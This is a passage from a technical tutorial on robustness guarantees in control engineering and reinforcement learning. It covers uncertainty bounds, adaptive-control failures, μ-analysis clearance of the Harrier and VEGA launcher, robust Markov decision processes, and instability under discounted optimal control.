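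In the running example, |S| never reaches 1. The limit does not apply there because L = 3/(s − 1) falls only as 1/s, which makes the integral −π/2. No physical loop falls that slowly at all frequencies. With an actuator lag of 0.1 s, L falls as 1/s², the integral becomes π, and the peak of |S| rises to 1.26, near 5.5 rad/s.

In practice, feedback has little effect above some frequency Ω set by the hardware or by the accuracy of the model. A controller therefore can't spread the amplification thinly over a wide frequency range, as it could in theory. Almost all the amplification must occur below Ω, so the peak of |S| is at least about e^(πp/Ω) for a single real unstable pole p. With p = 1, this bound is 1.37 if Ω is 10 rad/s and 4.8 if Ω is 2 rad/s.

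Unstable poles and right-half-plane zeros also fix the values of S and T at particular points. A right-half-plane zero is a value z with positive real part at which P(z) = 0. A plant with one real zero of this kind first moves in the wrong direction after a step input. In every stable loop,

T(p) = 1 and S(z) = 1.

The maximum modulus principle then gives ‖W_T T‖∞ ≥ |W_T(p)| and ‖W_S S‖∞ ≥ |W_S(z)|. An engineer can check these bounds before attempting a design. For example, the performance weight (s + 0.75)/(2s + 0.02) exceeds 1 at every real z below 0.73, so no controller can achieve γ = 1 with this weight on a plant with such a zero. The zero prevents the closed loop from responding fast enough.

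An unstable pole p sets the opposite kind of limit. If the relative error weight satisfies |W_T(p)| ≥ 1, no controller can stabilise every plant in the set. The model must therefore be accurate up to frequencies beyond the speed of the instability.

Delay makes an unstable plant harder to control. For a plant with one real unstable pole p, one real right-half-plane zero z and a delay τ, Doyle's part of the workshop slides gives

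‖T‖∞ ≥ e^(pτ) · |z + p|/|z − p|.

Without the zero, the second factor is 1. If the running example has a delay of 1 s, ‖T‖∞ is at least e ≈ 2.72, so no linear controller can tolerate all relative errors of up to 37 per cent.

Doyle applies the bound to a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a delay of 0.3 s between seeing and acting. If the hand is much heavier than the stick, the unstable pole is √(g/l), where l is the stick's length and g is gravitational acceleration. ‖T‖∞ is at least 2.6 for a 1-metre stick and at least 19 for a 10-centimetre stick, which is why short sticks are hard to balance.

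These figures assume that the person watches the tip. If the person instead watches a point at height l₀, the system gains a zero at √(g/(l − l₀)). At the midpoint this zero is √2 times the pole, which raises the bound by a factor of 5.8 for any controller, to about 15 for the 1-metre stick.

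## Where the uncertainty bound comes from

Every guarantee so far applies only if the real plant belongs to the uncertainty set. The engineer can't prove this mathematically, because it is a claim about a physical machine, and has to support it with measurements, component tolerances and judgement.

### A stability proof for the wrong plants

Adaptive control shows how much this can matter. An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, to make the plant behave like a reference model. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers stabilise linear plants with unknown coefficients. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree (the number of poles minus the number of zeros) and an upper limit on the number of poles. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs,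 Valavani and colleagues examined what happens when a plant breaks these assumptions.

In their best-known example, the real plant is

P̃(s) = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

but the designer models only the first factor. The second factor is a pair of fast, well-damped poles at −15 ± 2i, which change the response by only 13 per cent at 1 rad/s. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). A fixed feedback gain of 1 would make the first-order model match it, and this gain is very robust. It passes the small-gain test for the omitted poles with a peak of about 0.21, and the real loop stays stable until the gain reaches 17.

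The adaptive controller does not keep its gain fixed. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to w(t)e(t), where w is the signal the gain multiplies and e is the difference between the outputs of the plant and the reference model. Suppose that w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin(ωt + φ). The average of their product is ½ac cos φ, so the gain drifts by

½ac cos φ × t

and has no limit, although w and e are both bounded. With an exact model, e dies away and the drift stops. With the omitted poles, the plant can't match the reference model at every frequency, so a sine wave in the reference leaves a lasting error. At 16.1 rad/s the phase lag of the real plant reaches 180 degrees, and in simulation a reference containing that frequency drives the loop unstable. A persistent disturbance at any frequency, or even a constant one, can also cause instability, because it also keeps e from settling at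 zero.

The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered a set that left out the fast dynamics every physical machine has. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence. They added that a sufficiently varied low-frequency reference can restore some robustness, though the algorithms may still tolerate only an extremely small error.

Later work repaired the algorithms. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) keeps the adaptive gain within preset limits. It proves that all signals then stay bounded for any reference and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. The proof still requires the plant's unmodelled dynamics to belong to that class.

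### Measuring the spread

The most direct way to build an uncertainty set is to measure many copies of the machine. Seiler and colleagues compare a low-order design model with experimental frequency responses from many hard disk drives, supplied by the manufacturer Seagate. On their normalised frequency scale, the model is accurate up to 2 or 3 rad/s. Above that, the drives differ from it in both gain and phase, so the usual phase margin of 45 degrees may be too small for a loop with a bandwidth above 2 or 3 rad/s.

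To turn such data into a weight, let P_k be the measured response of drive k and compute the largest relative error at each frequency:

r(ω) = max over k of |P_k(iω)/P(iω) − 1|.

The engineer then chooses a simple transfer function W whose magnitude exceeds r(ω) at every frequency, so the multiplicative set P(1 + WΔ) covers every measured response.

The next drive off the production line may still fall outside the bound. If the n measured drives and the next one are random draws from the same production, each is equally likely to have the largest error at a given frequency, so the next drive has it with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1 per cent after 99 drives. The chance that it has the largest error at at least one frequency is higher. Wear and temperature can also add errors that engineers cannot measure on new drives, so they leave some room between W and the data.

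Reliable measurements are often unavailable at high frequencies, so the engineer assumes a large error. For the uncertain spinning-body plant described earlier, NASA uses a weight on one input that allows an error of 10 per cent at low frequencies, 100 per cent at 20 rad/s and fifty times the modelled response at the highest frequencies. The other input's weight starts at 20 per cent and reaches 100 per cent at 45 rad/s.

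The engineer can't make W very large everywhere, because |W| must stay below 1 at any unstable pole of the plant, as the previous section showed.

### Refuting a set

Experiments can also show that an uncertainty set is too small. In model invalidation, software searches for a perturbation and a noise signal, each within its assumed bound, that together reproduce a record of inputs and outputs. If no such pair exists, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

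The running example, P = 1/(s − 1) with K = 3, shows the logic. Suppose the engineer allows a relative error of 20 per cent at all frequencies and applies a constant reference of 1. If the real gain is k times the modelled gain, the output settles at

3k/(3k − 1),

which lies between 1.38 and 1.71 for k between 0.8 and 1.2. A reading of 1.8 implies k = 0.75 and refutes the set. A reading of 1.6 implies k ≈ 0.89, so the set survives.

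Passing the test is only weak evidence that the plant lies in the set. A plant with an actuator lag of 0.5 s also lies outside the set, because its relative error exceeds 20 per cent above about 0.4 rad/s. But a lag has no effect on constant signals, so the output still settles at exactly the predicted 1.5. The engineer would need a faster test signal to find the error, and no finite list of experiments covers every signal the machine will receive.

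A large noise bound can also keep the data from ruling out a wrong uncertainty set. If the sensor may be off by 0.1, the reading of 1.8 could come from a true output of 1.7, which the set allows.

### Estimating a model and its error together

Statistics offers another route, in which the same data supply both the model and a bound on its error. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a plant that moves in discrete steps,

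x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where the controller can measure the state x exactly, the noise w is Gaussian, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost on x and u. Their method, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

1. Run N separate experiments with random inputs and estimate A and B by least squares.
2. Bound the errors of both estimates, with a stated probability that the bounds hold.
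3. Design a controller that works for every A and B within those bounds.

With n states and p inputs, both error bounds shrink in proportion to

√((n + p) log(1/η)/N),

where η is the probability that the bounds fail. Four times as many experiments therefore halve the bounds. The third step treats the estimation errors as a perturbation and uses an H-infinity norm constraint to keep the loop stable, much as in the small-gain test. If J is the cost of the resulting controller on the real plant and J* is the lowest possible cost, then for large enough N

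(J − J*)/J* ≤ C √((n + p) log(1/η)/N).

The constant C depends on the noise, the cost and the true plant, so the engineer can't calculate it exactly beforehand.

Computing the error bound from data replaces a judgement about the size of the error with a calculation, but the calculation assumes that the plant is linear and time-invariant and has exactly n states. If the engineer fits a one-state model to the three-state Rohrs plant, the estimates settle on the best one-state fit as the amount of data, N, grows. The formula then gives an ever smaller error bound, but the set of models within that bound never includes the real plant.

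When the assumptions do hold and data are plentiful, the robust step may not be worthwhile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, by Mania, Tu and Recht, analyses the simpler approach of treating the estimated model as exact. Once the estimation error is small enough, the extra control cost grows only with the square of the error, whereas the bound of Dean and colleagues grows in proportion to the error. Robust reinforcement learning also estimates uncertainty sets from data, but over transition probabilities, as the next section explains.

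### Clearing a flight control law

Before an aircraft flies, its manufacturer has to show the authorities that the control law works throughout the flight envelope, with all expected parameter errors and in various failure conditions. Engineers call this flight clearance. The traditional method in the European aerospace industry is to test every combination of the parameters' extreme values at a grid of flight conditions.

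Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, compared μ analysis with testing every combination of extreme parameter values, using a model of the research Harrier with five uncertain parameters. At three of seven flight conditions, μ analysis found worse stability margins than any combination of extremes. At one of these, the worst values of the pitch inertia and the centre of gravity lay near the middle of their ranges. Each added parameter also doubles the number of combinations, so μ analysis was faster with more than eight uncertainties.

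Space launchers usually go through Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers draw parameter values at random and check each case. Simplício, Bennani and colleagues (2016), in *Structured Singular Value Analysis of the VEGA Launcher in Atmospheric Flight*, applied μ analysis to Europe's small launcher, using data from its flight of 23 June 2015. Like most launchers, VEGA is unstable in the atmosphere without control, because the air pushes on it ahead of its centre of gravity. The uncertainty set included these tolerances:

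| Parameter | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Thrust | −10% to +15% |
| Dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) | −25% to +30% |
| Airspeed | ±8% |
| Centre of pressure, up to Mach 1 | ±25% |
| Centre of pressure, above Mach 1 | ±7% |
| Bending mode frequencies | ±20% |
| Actuation delay | ±40% |

The nominal values of the bending frequencies and their production spread came from earlier VEGA flights.

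With nominal parameters, the launcher's rigid-body motion had margins of more than 6.4 dB in gain and 131 ms in delay throughout the atmospheric flight, against requirements of 6 dB and 100 ms. But 60 seconds after lift-off, when aerodynamic forces are high, both the upper and the lower bound on μ exceeded 1 near 1.3 rad/s. Some combination of parameters within the tolerances therefore put the launcher at the edge of instability. That combination had stronger aerodynamic forces and less thrust, which left the nozzle less able to correct the launcher's attitude.

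On a frequency plot, this combination reduced the margins to 2.1 dB and 115 ms. A plant at the edge of instability should have no margin, and Simplício and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to numerical inaccuracies in the plot. The result is also slightly pessimistic, because they had added small complex parts to the real parameters. They call the conclusion unacceptable for a launcher and report that it contributed to a review of VEGA's stability requirements.

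None of 10,000 Monte Carlo samples was as bad. This is not surprising if several parameters have to be near their limits together. If a failure requires five independent parameters each to lie in the worst 5 per cent of its range, only about three in ten million uniformly sampled cases will meet this condition, and 10,000 samples have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. The randomised simulators that engineers use to train neural network controllers have the same weakness.

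But a rare failure may be an acceptable risk, and μ analysis gives no probabilities. If 10,000 Monte Carlo samples contain no failure, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.03 per cent, provided the assumed distribution is right. Simplício and colleagues describe their worst cases as extremely unlikely and recommend μ analysis as a complement to Monte Carlo simulation.

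They also ran the worst cases for several performance measures in a detailed nonlinear simulator. In those runs, the aerodynamic load exceeded its safety limit near Mach 3, whereas the nominal simulation stayed close to the flight data. The uncertainty set was still an approximation, because the model left out the interaction between bending and air loads, treated the damping of the bending modes as known, and let thrust and dynamic pressure vary independently although they are physically related.

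### Outside the linear model

Bates and colleagues list four classes of clearance criteria: linear stability, pilot handling, nonlinear stability and nonlinear handling. The last three are included because a linear certificate can fail for reasons unrelated to the size of Δ.

Saturation is the most common. Suppose the actuator in the running example can deliver at most 1 in either direction. Once y exceeds 1, even full opposite control gives

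dy/dt = y − 1 > 0,

so y keeps growing whatever the controller does. The margins computed earlier give no warning, because they assume that the actuator delivers what the controller commands. One can include saturation by treating it as a loss of gain. At a displacement y above 1/3, the actuator delivers a fraction 1/(3y) of the command, which stays above the loop's lower gain limit of 1/3 only while y is below 1. For VEGA, the corresponding safeguard is a separate requirement that the nozzle never reach its limits of deflection or bandwidth.

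Large manoeuvres take the plant away from the point where its linear model is accurate. In NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), the engineer linearises a nonlinear airframe model at one operating point and computes the margins there. If we add y³ to the running example, so that dy/dt = y + y³ + u, its linear model at y = 0 doesn't change, so all the margins stay the same. But with u = −3y, the output now grows without limit once it exceeds √2.

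For a wide operating range, engineers often switch between several controllers, as the Harrier team did at first. Testing each one separately is not enough. Consider two closed loops:

- dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂
- dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − x₂

Both have poles at −1 ± 31.6i and are stable. But if the system switches between them every quarter-turn, starting with the first loop at x₂ = 0, the state grows about ninefold every half-turn. Switching is safe if the system stays in each mode long enough for the state to decay. The VEGA analysis did not cover changes over time because it held the launcher model fixed at separate instants. Simplício and colleagues note that this only approximates the launcher's behaviour over the whole flight.

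Faults such as a jammed actuator or a lost sensor can change the plant far more than ordinary tolerances do. Engineers therefore model each expected failure separately and repeat the analysis, often with a backup actuator or a different controller. The guarantee covers only the failures they modeled.

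## Return bounds in robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning also makes a claim about every model in an uncertainty set, but the claim concerns reward instead of stability. In reinforcement learning a controller improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and the standard description of the task is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the controller takes an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities together form the transition kernel, which takes the place of the plant. The controller is a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The discounted return of a run is

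r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor β is below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return under one nominal kernel.

### A floor under the expected return

The robust return of a policy is its lowest expected return over all kernels in an uncertainty set. If the real system's kernel belongs to the set, the policy's expected return on the real system is at least this number.

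Consider a machine that earns 1 per step until it fails and nothing afterwards. If it fails with probability q at each step, its expected return V satisfies V = 1 + β(1 − q)V, so

V = 1/(1 − β(1 − q)).

Let β = 0.95, and suppose q is nominally 0.05 but could be anything from 0.05 to 0.10. The nominal return is 1/0.0975 ≈ 10.3 and the robust return is 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9.

This floor applies to the average over many runs. If q is 0.10, the machine fails within its first eight steps in about 57 per cent of runs, and those runs earn less than 6.9.

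The floor also depends on how the engineer chose the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), considers sets built from data. If such a set contains the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, the policy achieves its robust return with at least that probability. But the set contains the true kernel only if the estimates for all state-action pairs are within their error bounds at once. With 100 pairs, one simple way to reach 95 per cent is to let each bound fail with a probability of at most 0.05 per cent. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the radius of the set as a parameter of the model and does not claim that a ball around an estimated kernel covers the real one.

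### The robust Bellman equation

Finding the worst kernel is harder when there are many states. Researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that an imaginary opponent, called nature, can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state or each state-action pair. These choices do not constrain one another, like the separate blocks of Δ in the μ test.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of dynamic programming extend to rectangular sets. The journal version appeared in 2005, the same year as similar work by Nilim and El Ghaoui. If U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for one state and action, the highest robust return from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation

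V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and repeatedly replace it with the value of the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β, so with β = 0.95 less than 1 per cent of the initial error remains after 100 rounds.

The robust policy can differ from the nominal one. Suppose the operator can also run the machine gently, earning 0.7 per step with a failure probability that is nominally 0.02 and at most 0.03. Running at full speed has a nominal return of 10.3, slightly above the 10.1 for gentle running, but its robust return is 6.9, compared with 8.9 for gentle running.

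*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that the opponent gains nothing by varying its choice over time when returns are discounted and the sets are convex and rectangular. The lower bound of 6.9 therefore still holds if the failure probability changes from step to step within its range.

Planning against an adversarial environment can be too cautious. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the wind does not respond to a drone's control policy. They show that the robust return can also fail to separate good policies from bad ones. In their example, the only rewarding state is unreachable under some models in the uncertainty set, so every policy has a robust return of zero, but one action is twice as likely as the other to reach that state whenever it is reachable. Their algorithm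 picks, among the policies with the highest robust return, one that no other policy beats across the whole uncertainty set.

### Errors shared between states

A single physical error often affects several states, but a rectangular set lets the error in each state vary independently. Suppose the machine alternates between a hot job and a cold one, and its oil may be too thin or too thick. With the thinnest oil, the failure probability is 0.10 in the hot job and 0.05 in the cold one. As the oil gets thicker, the first probability falls and the second rises by the same amount, until they have swapped. If the machine starts with the hot job, its lowest return for any oil is 8.1. A rectangular set also allows a probability of 0.10 in both jobs, which no oil produces, so the lowest return over that set is 6.9.

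The mismatch grows with the number of states. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball with the smallest box around it. In ten dimensions, the ball fills 0.25 per cent of the box, and most of the remaining volume lies near corners where many errors are large at once.

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on routes through a graph with n states, where only certain moves are possible and each visit to the starting state earns 1. The uncertainty set contains every kernel in which the probabilities of entering each state, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. This set is convex but not rectangular, because the condition on entering probabilities links the states. The worst-case kernel delays each new visit to the start as long as possible,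 but the same condition limits the average delay to n steps. The worst-case return is therefore as low as 1/(1 − βⁿ) exactly when some route visits every state once and comes back to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which solving a Bellman-type equation gives the robust return. Kumar and colleagues show that the known hardness proof does not apply to sets that bound the total error with a single norm, and they develop algorithms to evaluate policies on these sets. The problem may therefore be tractable for such sets, but their results do not prove that it is.

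The best policy may also need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a rewarding state, but which one depends on which of the two kernels in the set is the true one. With β = 0.95, a policy without memory can guarantee a return of at most 4.9, while one that picks at random once and remembers the result guarantees 9.3. If the set also contained every mixture of the two kernels, memory would not help, because under one of those mixtures both actions would be equally good.

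### What the common sets contain

Most papers define U(s, a) as all distributions within some distance of the nominal one.

- A contamination set, as in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023), lets nature replace the nominal distribution with any other for a fraction R of the time. The worst expected value is then (1 − R) times the nominal one plus R times the value of the worst state, a formula given in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023).
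- A total variation set lets nature move a limited amount of probability from any outcomes to any others.
- A Wasserstein set also charges for distance, so nature can move much probability a short way or a little a long way.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) and chi-square sets limit how far nature can change the ratio q(s′)/p(s′) between the new and the nominal probabilities.

The table applies these sets to the machine. The radius in each row is just large enough to raise a nominal failure probability of 0.05 to 0.10. The last two columns use the same radius for a nominal model in which the machine never fails.

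| Set | Radius | Worst failure probability if the model says 0 | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.053 | 0.053 | 10.0 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10.3 |
| Wasserstein (working and failed states at distance 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10.3 |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0 | 20 |
| KL | 0.021 | 0 | 20 |

A KL set of any finite radius leaves out every transition that the nominal model calls impossible. The formula for its worst case shows why:

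min over q of E_q[V] = max over λ > 0 of ( −λ log E_p[e^(−V/λ)] − λρ ),

where ρ is the radius. At the best λ, nature multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−V/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Bad outcomes become more likely, but a probability of zero stays zero.

A simulator of a physical system often computes exactly one next state for each state and action. A KL set around such a transition contains only that transition, so the robust return equals the nominal return. If the real machine has slightly more friction than the simulated one, it reaches a different next state, and its transition lies outside the set. Adding noise to the simulator lets the set include other next states, but only those the noise can produce. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, shifting the next state by d gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a radius of 0.02 covers shifts of up to 0.2σ.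 A Wasserstein set of radius d covers every shift up to d, with or without noise. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) suggests KL-type sets for users who are confident about which outcomes are possible.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

The choice of set also affects how much data an algorithm needs to learn the robust policy. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, survey the known results and improve those for KL sets. Their analysis assumes finitely many states and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Apart from constants and logarithms, ordinary reinforcement learning then needs

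1/((1 − β)³ε²)

samples per state-action pair to come within ε of the best return. For a total variation set of radius ρ the requirement is

1/((1 − β)²ε²) × min(1/ρ, 1/(1 − β)).

With β = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, this is a quarter of the ordinary requirement, so the robust policy is easier to learn.

For KL sets, the number of samples needed can depend on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. When the radius is very small, the learner needs as many samples as in ordinary learning. At a radius of log(1/p_min) or more, nature can make the rarest outcome certain, and the learner needs about 1/p_min samples per pair, roughly enough to see each possible outcome. In the machine example with q = 0.05, this radius is about 3.0, where the machine fails after one step and the robust return is 1. For radii between these extremes, Wang and colleagues narrow the gap between the upper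 and lower bounds but do not close it everywhere.

Rare outcomes can also make an estimated KL set misleading. If the true failure probability is 0.05, 50 samples have an 8 per cent chance of containing no failures. In that case, the estimated model assigns failure zero probability, and the computed robust return is 20.

Huang and colleagues extend such guarantees to continuous states and neural networks. Their bounds on the robust return hold only if the data cover the relevant states and actions and the unknown dynamics satisfy regularity conditions. An engineer cannot verify those conditions by inspecting the trained network.

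### Trained adversaries and approximate values

For a fixed policy, proving a floor doesn't require the exact robust return. It is enough to find a bounded function v with

v(s) ≤ r(s, a) + β · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′)

at every state s, where a is the policy's action there. Any such v is a lower bound on the robust return from s, and so serves as a certificate. For the machine, v = 6.8 passes because 1 + 0.855 × 6.8 ≈ 6.81, whereas v = 7 fails because the right-hand side is only 6.985.

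Deep reinforcement learning replaces v with a neural network trained on sampled states. If the inequality fails by at most e at any state, v − e/(1 − β) is still a valid lower bound on the return, so with β = 0.95 an error of 0.1 per step lowers the bound by 2. But training typically reduces the average error over the samples, which does not bound the largest error over a continuous state space.

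Finding the minimum over the set is also difficult. Many methods train a second network as an adversary that chooses the dynamics. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) does this, but only approximates its KL set. Even an adversary that stays inside the set shows only that the return can fall to a certain level, not that it can't fall lower. If the adversary finds only q = 0.08 for the machine, the estimated return is 7.9, although the robust return is 6.9. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, criticise such methods because the worst case may lie between the models they try.

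Kim and Sreenath instead train a network to predict the best λ in the KL formula. A wrong λ is safe in principle because the formula takes a maximum over λ, so any other value gives a lower result. But the calculation still uses a learned V and a finite sample of next states. Even with an exact V, averaging e^(−V/λ) over a few samples overestimates the worst-case value on average, because the samples often miss rare bad outcomes. Kim and Sreenath report better performance than other robust methods under changed dynamics. These tests support the training objective but do not establish a lower bound on return across the whole uncertainty set.

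### The maximum entropy lower bound

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used family of deep methods, comes with a proved lower bound and needs no adversary. It adds the entropy of the policy's action choice to the reward, which favours policies that act more randomly where the task allows it. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this maximises a lower bound on a robust return, under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. The reward must be positive, and the next state must have finite entropy, which excludes deterministic motion in a continuous space. For a task of N steps, the engineer must also train on the modified reward

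(1/N) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state.

The entropy term requires a good model of the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped.

The uncertainty set is unusual too. For each step, take the logarithm of the ratio p/p̃ summed over all actions and next states, where p is the nominal kernel and p̃ the real one. The set contains every p̃ for which the total, averaged over the policy's nominal runs, is at most some budget b. If J is the maximum entropy objective with the modified reward, the return under any such kernel is at least

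N e^(J − b).

(The published formula omits b. For a single step with a reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, it would give a floor of 2, which is above the true value even with the entropy bonus included.)

For a fixed b, raising J raises the guaranteed return, but the guarantee can still be too low to be useful. If every transition is possible, the set excludes even the nominal kernel unless b is at least the entropy of completely random actions and transitions. Suppose the actual entropy is 0.1 per step below that in a 100-step task with a reward of 1 per step. The guaranteed return is then 100e^(−10), or about 0.005.

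The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated peg insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst displacement of the hole. At displacements of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum entropy policy succeeded. At larger displacements, both it and the standard policy failed. Across their tests, the benefit appeared only with a large weight on entropy. They caution that maximum entropy policies may not be robust over the more common KL or H-infinity sets.

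## Stability margins and return bounds compared

A stability margin and a robust return both hold for every member of an uncertainty set, but neither implies the other. The table compares a small-gain or μ guarantee with a robust return over a rectangular set.

| | Stability margin | Robust return |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | Every signal in the loop stays bounded | The expected discounted return is at least a stated number |
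| Over which set | A linear model combined with any stable Δ up to a given size | All transition kernels close to a nominal one |
| For how long | Without limit | Mainly over the first few multiples of 1/(1 − β) steps |
| What the perturbation may remember | Anything, because Δ can have hidden states of its own | The past may influence nature's choice, but not the range of next states it can choose from |
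| How to compute it | An H-infinity norm or a bound on μ | The robust Bellman equation |

### Discounting can hide instability

Consider a plant with no control input,

x_(t+1) = a x_t,

where a may lie anywhere between 0.98 and 1.02. Let each step cost x², with β = 0.9. Because this is a cost, the counterpart of the robust return is the highest discounted cost over the set. For a fixed a, the cost is a geometric series with sum

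x₀²/(1 − 0.9a²).

The discounted cost is largest at a = 1.02, where it equals about 15.7x₀². This bound is finite and correct, yet the state grows without limit for every a above 1. At a = 1.02 the state doubles every 35 steps, but the cost at step 35 is multiplied by only 0.025. The total cost stays finite for any a below 1/√0.9 ≈ 1.054.

The bound does limit how fast the state can grow, because no single term of the series can exceed the total. After t steps, |x_t| is at most 3.96 × 1.054^t times |x₀|, which is 6.7 times |x₀| after ten steps. A discount factor closer to 1 permits less growth per step, but the growth can still be fast in real time. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and β = 0.99, the discounted quadratic cost is finite even when the state grows by 28 per cent every second.

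A sufficiently low cost does prove stability. If x stayed at x₀ for ever, the cost would be x₀²/(1 − β), or 10x₀² here, so a lower cost is possible only if the state shrinks at some point. To turn this into a proof, let V(x) be the worst-case cost from x. Every plant in the set satisfies V(x) ≥ x² + βV(x_next), so

V(x_next) − V(x) ≤ ((1 − β)V(x) − x²)/β.

The right-hand side is negative whenever V(x) < x²/(1 − β). V then falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state whose steady decrease proves stability. In the example, 15.7 is above the limit of 10, so the test fails, as it should. If a could only lie between 0.98 and 0.99, the worst-case cost would be 8.5x₀², which is low enough to prove that every plant in the set is stable.

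### Optimal policies that destabilise the plant

A discounted optimum can be unstable even when the model is exact. Take the plant

x_(t+1) = 1.05x_t + u_t

with a cost of 0.001x² + u² per step and β = 0.9. The lowest cost has the form Px², and substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

0.9P² + 0.00685P − 0.001 = 0.

The positive solution is P ≈ 0.0297. The optimal policy is u = −0.027x, which gives a closed-loop factor of about 1.023, so the state grows by 2.3 per cent per step. Without discounting, the optimal policy is u = −0.106x, and the factor is 0.944.

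This happens because discounting makes the plant look more stable than it is. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves this for linear plants in continuous time. In discrete time, defining a new state β^(t/2)x_t and input β^(t/2)u_t turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one in which √β multiplies both coefficients of the plant. Here the state coefficient falls from 1.05 to 0.996, so the optimiser treats the plant as stable without control. Since the objective penalises control heavily in this example, the optimiser applies very little.

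Discounting can even lead an optimal controller to destabilise a stable plant. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two states and no noise:

- x₁ becomes −0.97x₁ + 2u
- x₂ becomes 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

With u = 0, both states decay to zero because x₁ affects x₂ but not the reverse. Feedback from x₂ lets it affect x₁. For discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal feedback makes the loop unstable. The loop is stable for smaller factors, where the controller hardly acts, and for larger ones, where future costs count for more.

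An engineer who knows the plant can simply compute the closed-loop eigenvalues. A learning algorithm may have only an estimate of the value function, so researchers have looked for stability tests that use it. One published test is the inequality derived above, applied to the state cost alone. For the plant with coefficient 1.05, it proves stability only for β above about 0.990, although the optimal loop is already stable for β above 0.935. In the two-state example, de Brusse and colleagues compare three tests:

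| Test | Discount factors for which it proves stability |
|---|---|
| The value function falls at every step, counting state and control costs | 0.97 to 1 |
| New sufficient condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| New exact condition | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The new sufficient condition is

β²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q − (1 − β)P > 0,

where xᵀPx is the value function, Q and R are the weights on state and control, and B is the input matrix. The proof assumes that the loop has a mode that does not decay and shows that this contradicts the Riccati equation. For a plant with one state the condition is exact, and it gives the threshold of 0.935. The exact condition for larger plants adds a further quadratic term to the value function to turn it into a Lyapunov function.

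If the application fixes β at a value that is too small, the engineer can look for a stabilising gain close to the optimal one. In the two-state example, de Brusse and colleagues find such gains by convex optimisation, and the discounted cost rises by less than 0.1 per cent. The increase is larger in the one-state example, where any stabilising gain has a discounted cost at least 18 per cent above the optimum. De Brusse and colleagues also modify policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it. Their version moves only part of the way to each improved gain, so that every gain it produces stabilises the plant.

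### When a discount factor near 1 is enough

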